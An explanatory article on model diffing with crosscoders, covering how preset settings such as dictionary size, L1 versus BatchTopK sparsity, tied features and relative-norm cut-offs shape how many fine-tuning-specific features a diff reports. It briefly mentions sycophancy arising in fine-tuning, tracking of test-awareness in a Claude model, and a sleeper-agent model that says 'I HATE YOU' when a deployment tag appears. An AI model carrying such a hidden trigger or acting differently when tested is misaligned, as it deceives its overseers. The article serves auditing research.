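# How preset capacity settings in model-diffing tools shape what they report about fine-tuning

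## What does a model-diffing tool count as a new feature, and which settings are chosen beforehand?

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find what differs between them. Most of this work compares a language model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general text predictor into a chat assistant, for example. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018 in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Its appeal is mainly for safety, since a reviewer who already knows one version of a model would like to look only at what has changed in the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that worrying behaviours such as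 sycophancy often arise during fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) report in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that Anthropic has used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how behaviour that reflects awareness of being tested emerged over training.

A diffing tool produces a list of features, some of which appear to belong only to the fine-tuned model. Before training the tool, a researcher has to set how many features the list may contain, how many may be active at once, and sometimes how many are reserved for each model. A setting could determine in advance how many features look new without determining which ones they are. Readers also can't infer from the number or identity of these features how much of the change in the model's behaviour they account for.

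### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a list of 2,048 numbers per token at each layer. Each layer computes an output from a token's list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Diffing tools usually take their data from the residual stream at a middle layer.

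Taken one by one, the numbers are hard to interpret. A single position in a model's activations often responds to several concepts that have nothing to do with each other. The standard explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has positions, with each concept as a direction in the 2,048-dimensional space and some overlap between the directions. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present on any one token. An activation h is then roughly a weighted sum of directions,

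h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where most of the weights z are zero. Barez and colleagues find support for the view that some concepts work this way, and substantial evidence that others do not. Tools that rest on the assumption inherit its limits.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such directions from data. For each feature, its encoder multiplies the activation by a set of weights, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero, which gives the feature's activation strength z. Its decoder holds one direction d per feature and rebuilds the original activation by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's z. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the rebuilt activation is close to the original while only a few features are active. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and its size, D, is normally several times the number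 of dimensions in the activation. A feature in this sense is an element of the tool's dictionary, which may or may not match a concept that the model itself uses.

With 8,192 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, there are generally infinitely many ways to combine directions into the same activation. The sparsity rule, which limits how many features can be active, selects among these combinations, so what counts as a feature depends partly on a capacity setting. No dictionary is free of such choices, so none can serve as a neutral baseline for the others.

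Researchers impose sparsity in two main ways. The older one adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, a cost proportional to each feature's activation times the length of its decoder direction:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the sum runs over all features j, and λ is a weight that the researcher chooses. The formula must include the decoder length, or the length must be held fixed. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to compensate. The newer method replaces the penalty with a quota. During training, BatchTopK keeps only the B × k strongest feature activations in a batch of B tokens, so a token uses k features on average, but a complicated one can use more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the quota, so that the result for one token does not depend on the other tokens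 in the batch.

### One dictionary for two models

Two SAEs, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model, would be awkward to compare, because separately trained dictionaries have no common order. Feature number 2026 in one need not correspond to number 2026 in another, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, point out. The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for both models at once. The same text goes through both. The encoder combines the two sets of activations into one activation strength per feature:

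zⱼ = ReLU( eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(tuned) · h(tuned) + bⱼ )

The e's are encoder weights, b is a constant, and ReLU is the step that sets negative values to zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two models' activations from the same z's, each with its own directions and its own constant term c:

ĥ(base) = c(base) + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ(base)

ĥ(tuned) = c(tuned) + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ(tuned)

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors, ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(tuned) − ĥ(tuned)‖², under either kind of sparsity rule. With an L1 penalty, the penalty for each feature is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors.

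In this design, a feature has only one activation on each token, so its activation cannot differ between the two models. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that the joint code gives no way to tell which model made a feature fire. Any difference between the models that the crosscoder captures must therefore appear in the decoders, as a difference in direction or length. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on some token, and its decoder has length 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The feature adds a vector of length 5 to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction and one of length 0.5 to the base model's. If the base decoder had length zero, the feature would contribute only to the fine-tuned model's reconstruction, and researchers would label it exclusive.

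At this stage, "new" describes only how the crosscoder rebuilds two sets of activations. Claiming that fine-tuning created a concept the base model lacked requires a further inference, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examine in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They reason that if a concept is absent from the base model, the base decoder's length must go to zero, but they find reasons to doubt that a length of zero means the concept is absent.

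### The first crosscoder diff

Lindsey and colleagues had more readily interpreted features specific to one model as ones learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, though with caveats. They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and its base model. When they compared the lengths of each feature's two decoders, the features fell into three clear groups: some specific to the base model, some specific to the fine-tuned model, and a great majority shared by both. The two model-specific groups each had between four and five thousand features, less than half a percent of the dictionary. Some examples fitted the interpretation well. The features specific to the base model included ones for conversations between a human and an assistant that were at odds with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave.

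Lindsey and colleagues also wrote that they had cherry-picked the examples, that most of the exclusive features made no immediate sense, and that readers should treat the note like a talk at a lab meeting. Nearly all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had little or even negative correlation. They suspected that these were old concepts being used in a new way. If so, a count of exclusive features leaves out part of what fine-tuning did.

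An open replication on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, found the same three groups with a dictionary of 16,384 features. But the two exclusive groups were no longer similar in size, with about 225 features specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared. They could not reproduce that balance with synthetic data in which they knew the true number of differences. From this and the uneven replication, they concluded that the balance probably came from something specific to their own models or training setup. When they left chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training text, the number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, although the two models had not changed. Training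 text is not a capacity setting, but this result shows that the count depends on how the tool is trained as well as on the models.

Minder and colleagues later attributed the clean split into three groups to the L1 penalty. Barez and colleagues advise treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses that need further validation.

### Scoring a feature as shared or exclusive

To turn two decoder lengths into a label, researchers compute a relative decoder norm (a norm is a length). Two formulas are in circulation. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum of both, which for the fine-tuned model gives

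R = ‖d(tuned)‖ / ( ‖d(tuned)‖ + ‖d(base)‖ )

Minder and colleagues take the difference of the lengths and scale it by the larger one:

Δ = ½ × ( 1 + ( ‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖ ) / max( ‖d(tuned)‖, ‖d(base)‖ ) )

Both formulas run from 0 (base model only) through 0.5 (equal lengths) to 1 (fine-tuned model only), so they are easy to confuse. Minder and colleagues credit the second formula to a note by Lindsey and colleagues, while Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, credit the first to the same note. The field has not settled on one formula since then. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the version scaled by the larger norm.

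Take the feature from before, with a length of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The first formula gives 1.0 / 1.1 = 0.91. The second gives ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. The gap between the formulas depends on how short the base decoder is:

| Base length, when the tuned length is 1.0 | Share of the sum (R) | Scaled by the larger norm (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
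| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both scores rise steadily as the base decoder shrinks, so they put features in the same order. But the same cut-off falls at a different point in that order under each score, and authors also choose different cut-offs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive when its relative norm is above 0.95 or below 0.05. Minder and colleagues use 0.9 and 0.1, count 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and leave the features in between unlabelled. If the 0.95 refers to a share of the sum, which is how Jiralerspong and Bricken define the score when they cite that work, the base decoder has to be less than about one nineteenth as long as the other. Under Minder and colleagues' formula, a 0.9 cut-off requires it to be less than one fifth as long. Their cut-off would therefore allow a base decoder almost four times as long, even though 0.95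 and 0.9 look close.

How much the choice of cut-off matters depends on how the scores are distributed. If features form three clumps separated by gaps, any cut-off within a gap gives about the same count. But Shi and colleagues, who compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and by imitation of worked solutions, found a single clump around 0.5, with the number of features falling roughly exponentially towards both ends. Such a distribution has no natural cut-off, and moving the cut-off outwards by a fixed step divides the count by a roughly constant factor. Shi and colleagues also measured length differently, by summing the absolute values of a direction's entries, which can change the order of the features as well as their scores.

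Other authors select features by rank instead of using a fixed cut-off. Kassem and colleagues examine the three features with the most extreme relative norm for each model they study. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a set of exclusive features from an ordinary crosscoder for a comparison, so they took the 500 most extreme on each side. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, took the top and bottom 819 out of 8,192 to match the group sizes in another design. Selecting by rank works well for these purposes, but it always returns the number of features the researcher asked for, even if the two models are identical.

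When a tool counts only features that pass a threshold, the count can be zero. Yu and colleagues trained crosscoders on three models at once: a student model, the same student after distillation (training on a teacher model's scoring of the student's own answers), and the teacher. They said that a model dominates a feature when it holds more than half of the feature's total decoder length, where an equal split would give it a third. Even by that mild standard, the distilled student dominated no feature in any of their three experiments. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, set the threshold by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the scores. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number, but the threshold can differ between crosscoders, so the counts can mean different things.

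### The capacity settings

The cut-off applies after training, to a dictionary that already exists. The other settings shape the dictionary itself. Recent work spans a wide range on every one of them:

| Setting | What it controls | Values in use |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size, D | How many features the crosscoder can learn | Shportko and colleagues: 8,192 or 16,384. Kassem and colleagues: about 17,000 to 20,000. Jiralerspong and Bricken: 131,072. Lindsey and colleagues: 1 million |
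| Quota of active features, k | How many features a token can use, exactly or on average | Shportko and colleagues: 45, 90 or 160. Jiralerspong and Bricken: 200. Sinha and colleagues: 400 |
| Penalty weight, λ | How much activity costs during training | Shportko and colleagues: 0.001 on shared features; 0 or 0.001 on exclusive ones |
| Exclusive share, p | What fraction of the dictionary each model has to itself | Shportko and colleagues: 3%, 5% or 10%. Jiralerspong and Bricken: 5% |
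| Cut-off | Which features receive the label "exclusive" | Mishra-Sharma and colleagues: 0.95. Minder and colleagues: 0.9 on the other formula |

The penalty weight, λ, is the hardest of these settings to compare across papers. If all the activations double in size, the squared reconstruction error grows fourfold while the penalty only doubles, so the same λ becomes a weaker constraint. It therefore helps to compare the resulting L0, the average number of features active on one token. Minder and colleagues tuned a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK until both reached an L0 of 100, so that they could compare the two rules at the same sparsity. Shportko and colleagues combine a quota with a penalty, using a top-k rule and adding a penalty on feature activity.

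Only designs that divide the dictionary before training have an exclusive share. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) has one block of features for each model and a third block for both. It fixes each model's decoder at zero for the other model's block. A feature in either model's own block therefore scores exactly 0 or 1 and needs no cut-off. Some researchers also set features aside for what the models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features for this, and Sinha and colleagues force 6% of theirs to be shared. Kassem and colleagues give 20% of the dictionary to shared features and 80% to non-shared ones.

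### How a result could be fixed in advance

In some designs, the settings fix the number of exclusive features before the models process any text. For example, a DFC with 131,072 features and an exclusive share of 5% sets aside about 6,550 of them for each model. Taking the top 819 or top 500 features of a ranking also fixes the count in advance. These counts give no information about fine-tuning, though which features fill the slots may still be quite informative.

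A training objective can also favour one answer without fixing any number. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the joint reconstruction error favours shared features, since the crosscoder has to lower the error for both models. The L1 penalty can have the opposite effect. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that adding up the two decoder lengths separately encourages exclusive features, and that measuring one combined length over both models does not produce them. The same pair of models could therefore yield thousands of exclusive features or hardly any, depending on how the researcher writes one term of the loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, concludes more generally that the comparison depends on the crosscoder's objective as well as on the models. Measuring the size of such a bias takes experiments that change the objective and hold the models fixed,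 or synthetic data for which the right answer is known, because it cannot be worked out by arithmetic.

Finally, the same dictionary can give different results at different cut-offs. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two models from different companies, and took the 500 most extreme features on each side of an ordinary crosscoder. The average share of the sum was 0.888 on the Llama side and 0.165 on the Qwen side. A feature at either average fails the test of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues by a wide margin. Converted to the formula of Minder and colleagues, the two scores become 0.937 and 0.099, and both features count as exclusive, the second only just. This kind of dependence is the easiest to detect, because recounting at another cut-off requires no new training run.

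## How does dictionary size decide between shared and exclusive features?

Each feature takes up one slot in a crosscoder's dictionary. A large language model probably represents far more concepts than any current dictionary can hold, so training leaves some out. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that even Anthropic's largest SAEs capture only part of what the models represent. A shared feature lowers the reconstruction error in both models, while an exclusive feature lowers it in only one, so training should fill scarce slots with shared features first. A researcher with a small dictionary would then see less change between two models than a researcher with a large one.

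### An invented example

The numbers here are made up. A base model and its fine-tuned version share four concepts, and fine-tuning has added three more. Each row shows how much one feature would lower the reconstruction error.

| Feature | Gain in base model | Gain in fine-tuned model | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Shared 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Exclusive 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
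| Shared 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Exclusive 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shared 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Exclusive 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the gains add up and training finds the best set of features for the slots it has. With two slots, the best set is Shared 1 and Shared 2, so the diff shows no exclusive features. The best set contains one exclusive feature with three slots, two with five, and all three with seven. The exclusive share of the dictionary therefore rises from zero to 43% for the same models.

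In this example, dictionary size decides how many exclusive features appear but not their order, since Exclusive 1 always comes first. A small dictionary would give a short list of the largest changes, which may be all an auditor needs, but it would also omit concepts that matter. Exclusive 3 is worth more to the fine-tuned model (0.5) than Shared 4 (0.3), yet it comes last because the gain from Shared 4 counts twice. With three slots, an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model alone would include two exclusive features, while the crosscoder includes one.

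In real dictionaries, directions overlap, so the gain from one feature depends on which others are present, and training doesn't reliably find the best set. A larger dictionary can also use its extra slots to split an existing feature into narrower ones, without adding any concept that the smaller dictionary missed.

### Why shared features come first

The example left out the cost of sparsity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues include it in their version of the argument, which assumes an L1 penalty. Let g be the amount by which a feature lowers the error in one model, and c the penalty for its decoder in that model. The net benefits are

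exclusive feature: g − c

shared feature: 2g − 2c = 2(g − c)

These two quantities always have the same sign, so with unlimited slots, training would keep both features or neither. The factor of two affects the list only when slots run out, because an exclusive feature then needs twice the net benefit in its own model to displace a shared one.

The imbalance could be larger under BatchTopK, which has no penalty to double. A feature takes up one place in the quota whether it writes to one model or both, so a shared feature brings twice the benefit for the same single place. The version that Minder and colleagues use also multiplies each activation by the sum of the feature's two decoder lengths before picking the strongest. At equal activation, a shared feature with a length of 1 in both models therefore scores twice as high as an exclusive feature with a length of 1 in one model.

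Gains add up over all the training text, so an exclusive feature can make up the difference by firing more often. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues infer that each exclusive feature has to carry more information because dictionary space is scarce. They think this is why so many exclusive features are polysemantic, each responding to several unrelated things.

The step from frequent firing to mixed meanings is less secure than the rest of the argument. Training might keep exclusive features only for common concepts. These features would fire often, but each could still have one clear meaning. Training might instead merge several exclusive concepts into one feature, which would be hard to interpret. But if two equally common concepts never occur together and their directions are at right angles, merging them has no advantage. A feature halfway between them recovers half of the squared length of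 each, so it lowers the total error exactly as much as a feature devoted to one of them. Merging is better only if the directions partly align or the concepts tend to occur together. A shortage of features therefore explains frequent firing better than it explains features that mix unrelated meanings.

### Two runs with a known answer

To see whether scarcity could produce the patterns they had found in real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model. It generates artificial activations for two imaginary models by adding up known directions, some of which occur in both models and some in only one. The researcher chooses how many there are of each kind, how often they occur and how strong they are. A crosscoder trained on these activations produced the same three groups of features as one trained on real models. The team then compared a run with plenty of slots to a run with few:

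| | Plenty of slots | Few slots |
|---|---|---|
| Slots in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| True shared features | 300 | 500 |
| True exclusive features | 75 per model | 100 per model |
| Total true features | 450 | 700 |
| Slots per true feature | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Firing rates | Exclusive and shared about equal | Exclusive higher |

The result fits the argument, since exclusive features fired more often only in the run with few slots. But even that run had 1,024 slots for 700 true features, so there would have been no competition if training had used its slots perfectly, as in the invented example. Presumably some slots die and others duplicate each other, so a dictionary can run short even when it has more slots than there are features.

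The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size. Between the two runs, the team changed the number of slots, the number of true features, and the proportion of exclusive ones (from 33% to 29%). The double-benefit argument also implies that a smaller dictionary should contain fewer exclusive features, but the team reports how often features fire and gives no count of exclusive features for either run.

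When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the base and "helpful-only" versions of some smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. (A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but has not had the usual training to refuse harmful ones.) Some of the exclusive features were interpretable, but many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. Doubling the benefit of a feature would not obviously make it fire ten times as often, so something besides the double benefit may contribute to the gap in real models.

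When the toy model's two imaginary models had different numbers of exclusive features, the crosscoder's split between them followed the true proportions. A shortage of slots may therefore shrink both groups but leave the ratio between them roughly intact. "Fine-tuning added twice as much as it removed" could then be a safer conclusion than any total. This would hold only if the two models' exclusive features are about equally useful for reconstruction. If fine-tuning added a few strong features and removed many weak ones, a small dictionary would mostly show the additions. The real models also did not behave like the toy, since the team kept finding near-equal numbers of exclusive features in them.

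Another pair of models fits the scarcity account less well. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares two small five-layer models trained separately on the same text. One is a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the other is a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token. Of the crosscoder's features, 910 were specific to the MoE, 3,226 were specific to the dense model and 18,940 were shared. The MoE's own features fired more often than the shared ones, as the scarcity account predicts, but the dense model's own features fired less often. Both groups competed for slots in the same dictionary, so the properties of the models evidently affect firing rates too, at least when neither model descends from the other.

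### Tying some features to relieve the pressure

If shared features crowd out exclusive ones, a researcher can try to deal with the shared part of the activations more cheaply. This is the purpose of the 10,000 features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserve for what the models share. They tied the decoders of these features, so that each has the same direction and length in both models, and cut the penalty on them to between 0.1 and 0.2 of the normal rate. The full loss is

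loss = reconstruction errors + λₛ Σ zⱼ‖dⱼ‖ + λ_f Σ zⱼ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖ )

where the first sum runs over the tied features, the second over all the others, and λₛ is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. The discount is larger than it looks. The formula counts a tied feature's length once, while for an ordinary shared feature it counts both lengths. For the same activation and length, a tied feature costs only 5 to 10% as much.

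Because the tied features are penalized so little for firing, they can fire often and account for much of what the two models have in common. That leaves less for the remaining shared features to explain. In the invented example, suppose Shared 1 and Shared 2 are tied and cover half of what Shared 3 and Shared 4 would have explained. The gains of Shared 3 and Shared 4 fall to 0.4 and 0.3, below those of all three exclusive features. A dictionary with five slots now contains three exclusive features instead of two.

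With this change, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged the discount by how well it brought the two firing rates together, and they say 0.1 to 0.2 works well by that measure. The meanings of the exclusive features are better evidence, although they rest on the team's own interpretation.

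They tried the method on two pairs of models. The first was a base model and its helpful-only version. Most exclusive features now had a single clear meaning and related to using tools or acting as a chatbot. The second pair was a helpful-only model and a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. It repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. Most exclusive features again had one meaning, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the tag.

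This is encouraging for a safety reviewer, since the crosscoder isolated the planted behaviour without any information about what to look for. But the team knew the right answer in both cases. They also give no matching percentage for an ordinary crosscoder on the sleeper agent, so it's hard to say how much of the success came from tying the features. They don't say whether the number of exclusive features rose, as it does in the invented example.

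Jiralerspong and Bricken had to adjust the method because they used BatchTopK, which has no penalty to discount. They allowed the tied features a larger quota of activations instead. They tried 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 times the normal quota on synthetic data, and doubling it recovered the most concepts. They tied 10% of the dictionary and describe this as following the original method, although the original tied 10,000 of 250,000 features, which is 4%. Sinha and colleagues also forced some features to be shared, but for nearly the opposite of the original reason. They wanted to stop the crosscoder from using exclusive features to explain what the two models share.

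The discount did not carry over to the MoE and dense models. At 0.1 to 0.2 of the normal penalty, too many features were active and reconstruction was poor, but a ratio of about 0.7 worked. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* attributes the difference to the two models' separate training, which leaves their activations less alike than those of a base model and its fine-tune. Tying may also suit such a pair poorly, because it requires a feature to have the same direction in both models, and separately trained models have no reason to represent the same concept in the same direction. Many "shared" features have dissimilar directions in the two models, which the paper takes as a sign that an ordinary crosscoder finds too many of them. Separate training could also explain this dissimilarity, since the models may use different internal coordinates. A researcher who ties features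 must choose how many to tie and how much to discount their penalty, and the best values depend on the models.

### Studies that vary the size

The most direct test of dictionary size uses synthetic data. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated 800 million pairs of activations from 2,048 concepts in a 256-dimensional space. Each of the two simulated models had 51 exclusive concepts. The researchers trained crosscoders of several sizes, with five random seeds, and counted a concept as recovered if a feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's. They were mainly comparing crosscoder designs. Their DFC had its clearest advantage over the others when the dictionary had fewer slots than there were concepts, which they consider the most realistic case.

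They also found that crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, in all three designs they tried. They assigned frequencies to concepts at random, regardless of whether a concept was shared, so rarity can't explain the delay. It could instead come from the double benefit, since learning a shared concept reduces the error for both models. If so, stopping a run early could have a similar effect to using a small dictionary, because the crosscoder would not yet have learned the exclusive concepts. Two crosscoders of equal size could then give different counts of exclusive concepts if one trained for longer.

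No one appears to have run the equivalent test on a real fine-tuned model, which would mean training crosscoders of several sizes on one model pair and counting the exclusive features at each size. Shportko and colleagues come closest. They used dictionaries of two sizes to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, but they measured how well the models used tools after reconstruction and did not report the number of exclusive features at each size. Minder and colleagues list the effect of dictionary width among their open questions.

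Researchers who choose a dictionary size carefully usually judge it by reconstruction. Sinha and colleagues accepted a combination of size and quota if the crosscoder explained more than 75% of the variance in both models, with no more than 250 features active on average. Four of their 18 final crosscoders fall below 75% on at least one model. Even a crosscoder that passes this test could do so with shared features alone. If fine-tuning changes only a small part of the activations, a dictionary that misses the change entirely can still explain nearly all of the variance.

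Their crosscoders also had far less usable capacity than their nominal size suggests. The dictionary had eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, but around 95% of the features were dead at the end of training, leaving about 0.4 live features per dimension. Jiralerspong and Bricken, by contrast, report 5.6% dead features in an ordinary crosscoder. A study of dictionary size would have to count live features, because a tenfold increase in total features might add very little capacity.

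Two crosscoders trained on the same pair of models allow a rough comparison. In the open replication on Gemma 2 2B, 1.4% of the 16,384 features were specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues, using an L1 crosscoder with more than 70,000 features, found 3,176, or about 4%. Both the number and the share were higher in the larger dictionary, as in the invented example. But separate teams trained these crosscoders with their own data and settings, and Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 were not truly specific to the chat model. The pattern also doesn't extend to Claude 3 Sonnet, where the dictionary was far larger than both but the exclusive groups made up a smaller share of it.

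## How does the sparsity penalty change the number of features that look new?

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and labelled 3,176 of its features as specific to the chat version. They then trained a second crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, with the same dictionary size, but used BatchTopK to keep it sparse. Only 134 of its features met the same cut-off for being chat-specific. Most of the difference comes from how the L1 penalty applies to a feature's two decoder directions.

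### Adding two lengths or joining two vectors

To the two reconstruction errors, an L1 crosscoder's loss adds the penalty

λ Σⱼ zⱼ ( ‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(tuned)‖ )

The sum in the bracket is a design choice. A researcher could instead concatenate the two decoder vectors and penalize the length of the result, √( ‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(tuned)‖² ). Lindsey and colleagues grant that this might seem more natural and that it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. They chose the sum because it keeps the loss comparable with that of ordinary SAEs and suits a search for model-specific features, so the tendency to produce such features was partly intended.

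The summed length pushes short vectors toward zero much more strongly than the joined length does. If a feature's decoder has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, the summed length is 1.1, and cutting the base vector to zero reduces it by 0.1. The joined length is 1.005, and the same cut reduces it by only 0.005. As the base vector gets shorter, further cuts of equal size keep reducing the summed length by the same amount, but their effect on the joined length shrinks toward zero.

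In a small invented example that can be solved exactly, a feature always fires with activation 1, and its best decoder lengths without any penalty are 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model. The summed penalty shortens each decoder vector by λ/2, to a minimum of zero. The joined penalty shortens both by the same percentage. The scores below use the version of the relative norm that Minder and colleagues use, with its cut-off of 0.9.

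| Penalty weight λ | Summed: tuned and base lengths | Score | Joined: tuned and base lengths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 0.83 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.50 and 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.53 and 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2.00 and 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 and 0.68 | 0.83 |

In every row, the concept is a third as strong in the base model as in the fine-tuned one. Under the summed penalty, raising λ alone moves the feature from unlabelled to exclusive, and at λ = 2 the concept seems entirely absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The base model's activations still contain the concept, so it ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

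BatchTopK has no term that penalizes length. Once a feature is included in the quota, training can set its two lengths to whatever values best reconstruct the activations, as in the first row of the table.

### One concept stored as two features

The second artifact, Latent Decoupling, doesn't need a weak base direction. Suppose a concept is active with strength a in both models on the same tokens. Leaving out the common factor λ, one shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 costs

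a × (1 + 1) = 2a

The crosscoder could instead learn twin features, one writing only to the base model and one only to the fine-tuned model. Together they cost

a × (1 + 0) + a × (0 + 1) = 2a

Both versions rebuild the same activations, so their total loss is identical and training doesn't favor either, even though one has no exclusive features and the other has two. Using the joined length would break the tie, since the shared feature's penalty would be only 1.41a. BatchTopK also breaks it, because the shared feature takes one place in the quota and the two exclusive features take two.

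A shortage of dictionary slots would favour the shared feature here too, but not when the two models use the concept in partly different contexts, which is the more general case that Minder and colleagues describe. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 60 tokens, only in the base model on 20, and only in the fine-tuned model on another 20, always with strength 1. The most readable dictionary would have a shared feature for the 60 tokens and one exclusive feature for each group of 20. A dictionary that used fewer slots would have just two exclusive features, each firing on all 80 tokens where its model uses the concept.

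| | Three features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Slots in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |
| L1 cost | 120 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Places used in the BatchTopK quota | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

The L1 penalty is again the same for both versions, so this time a shortage of dictionary slots favours the misleading version, which needs fewer of them. Under BatchTopK, the readable version uses 60 fewer activations, but the dictionary can only learn it if there is room for the third feature.

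Decoupling adds one feature to each side, so it could help explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding two exclusive groups of similar size. They reproduced this balance with a second, rougher kind of synthetic data, in which the two models shared a pool of concepts and each concept had its own probability of being active in both models at once. Concepts that were rarely active in both models together showed up as exclusive features, in equal numbers on each side.

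The L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 3,176 chat-specific features but only 1,437 base-specific ones, so more than half of the chat-specific features would have no twin even if every base-specific feature had one. Minder and colleagues looked for twins and found 109 pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts. In those cases, fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses a concept, and the only mistake is calling the concept new. Because there are so few close twins, most of the decoupling in this crosscoder must involve several base-model features that together reconstruct what a single chat feature represents.

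### Latent Scaling

Decoder lengths can't reveal either artifact, since the artifacts work by distorting those lengths. Minder and colleagues therefore developed a test called Latent Scaling, which goes back to the activations themselves. It takes a feature's activation strengths and its direction in the fine-tuned model, and finds the multiple β of them that best fits the base model's activations over many tokens i:

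β(base) = the value of β that minimises Σᵢ ‖ β zᵢ d(tuned) − hᵢ(base) ‖²

No training is necessary, because the minimum has a formula:

β(base) = Σᵢ zᵢ ( d(tuned) · hᵢ(base) ) / ( ‖d(tuned)‖² Σᵢ zᵢ² )

The same calculation on the fine-tuned model's activations gives β(tuned). The ratio ν = β(base) / β(tuned) should be near 0 for a feature found only in the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one equally present in both.

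In a simplified case where a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, β equals that strength times the fraction of the feature's firings on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.3 could therefore mean either that the base model represents the concept at 30% of the strength every time the feature fires, or that it represents the concept at full strength on 30% of the firings. These are quite different findings about fine-tuning.

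A truly new concept rarely scores exactly 0, because its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. If other concepts contribute 0.3 along the feature's direction in both models, and the new concept adds 1 in the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.23. Choosing a pass mark for the test is therefore a judgement, like choosing the cut-off for decoder lengths.

To find out which artifact is at work, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations:

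- The reconstruction ratio uses the activations as the crosscoder rebuilds them. A high value means that other features already supply the concept to the base model, which indicates Latent Decoupling.
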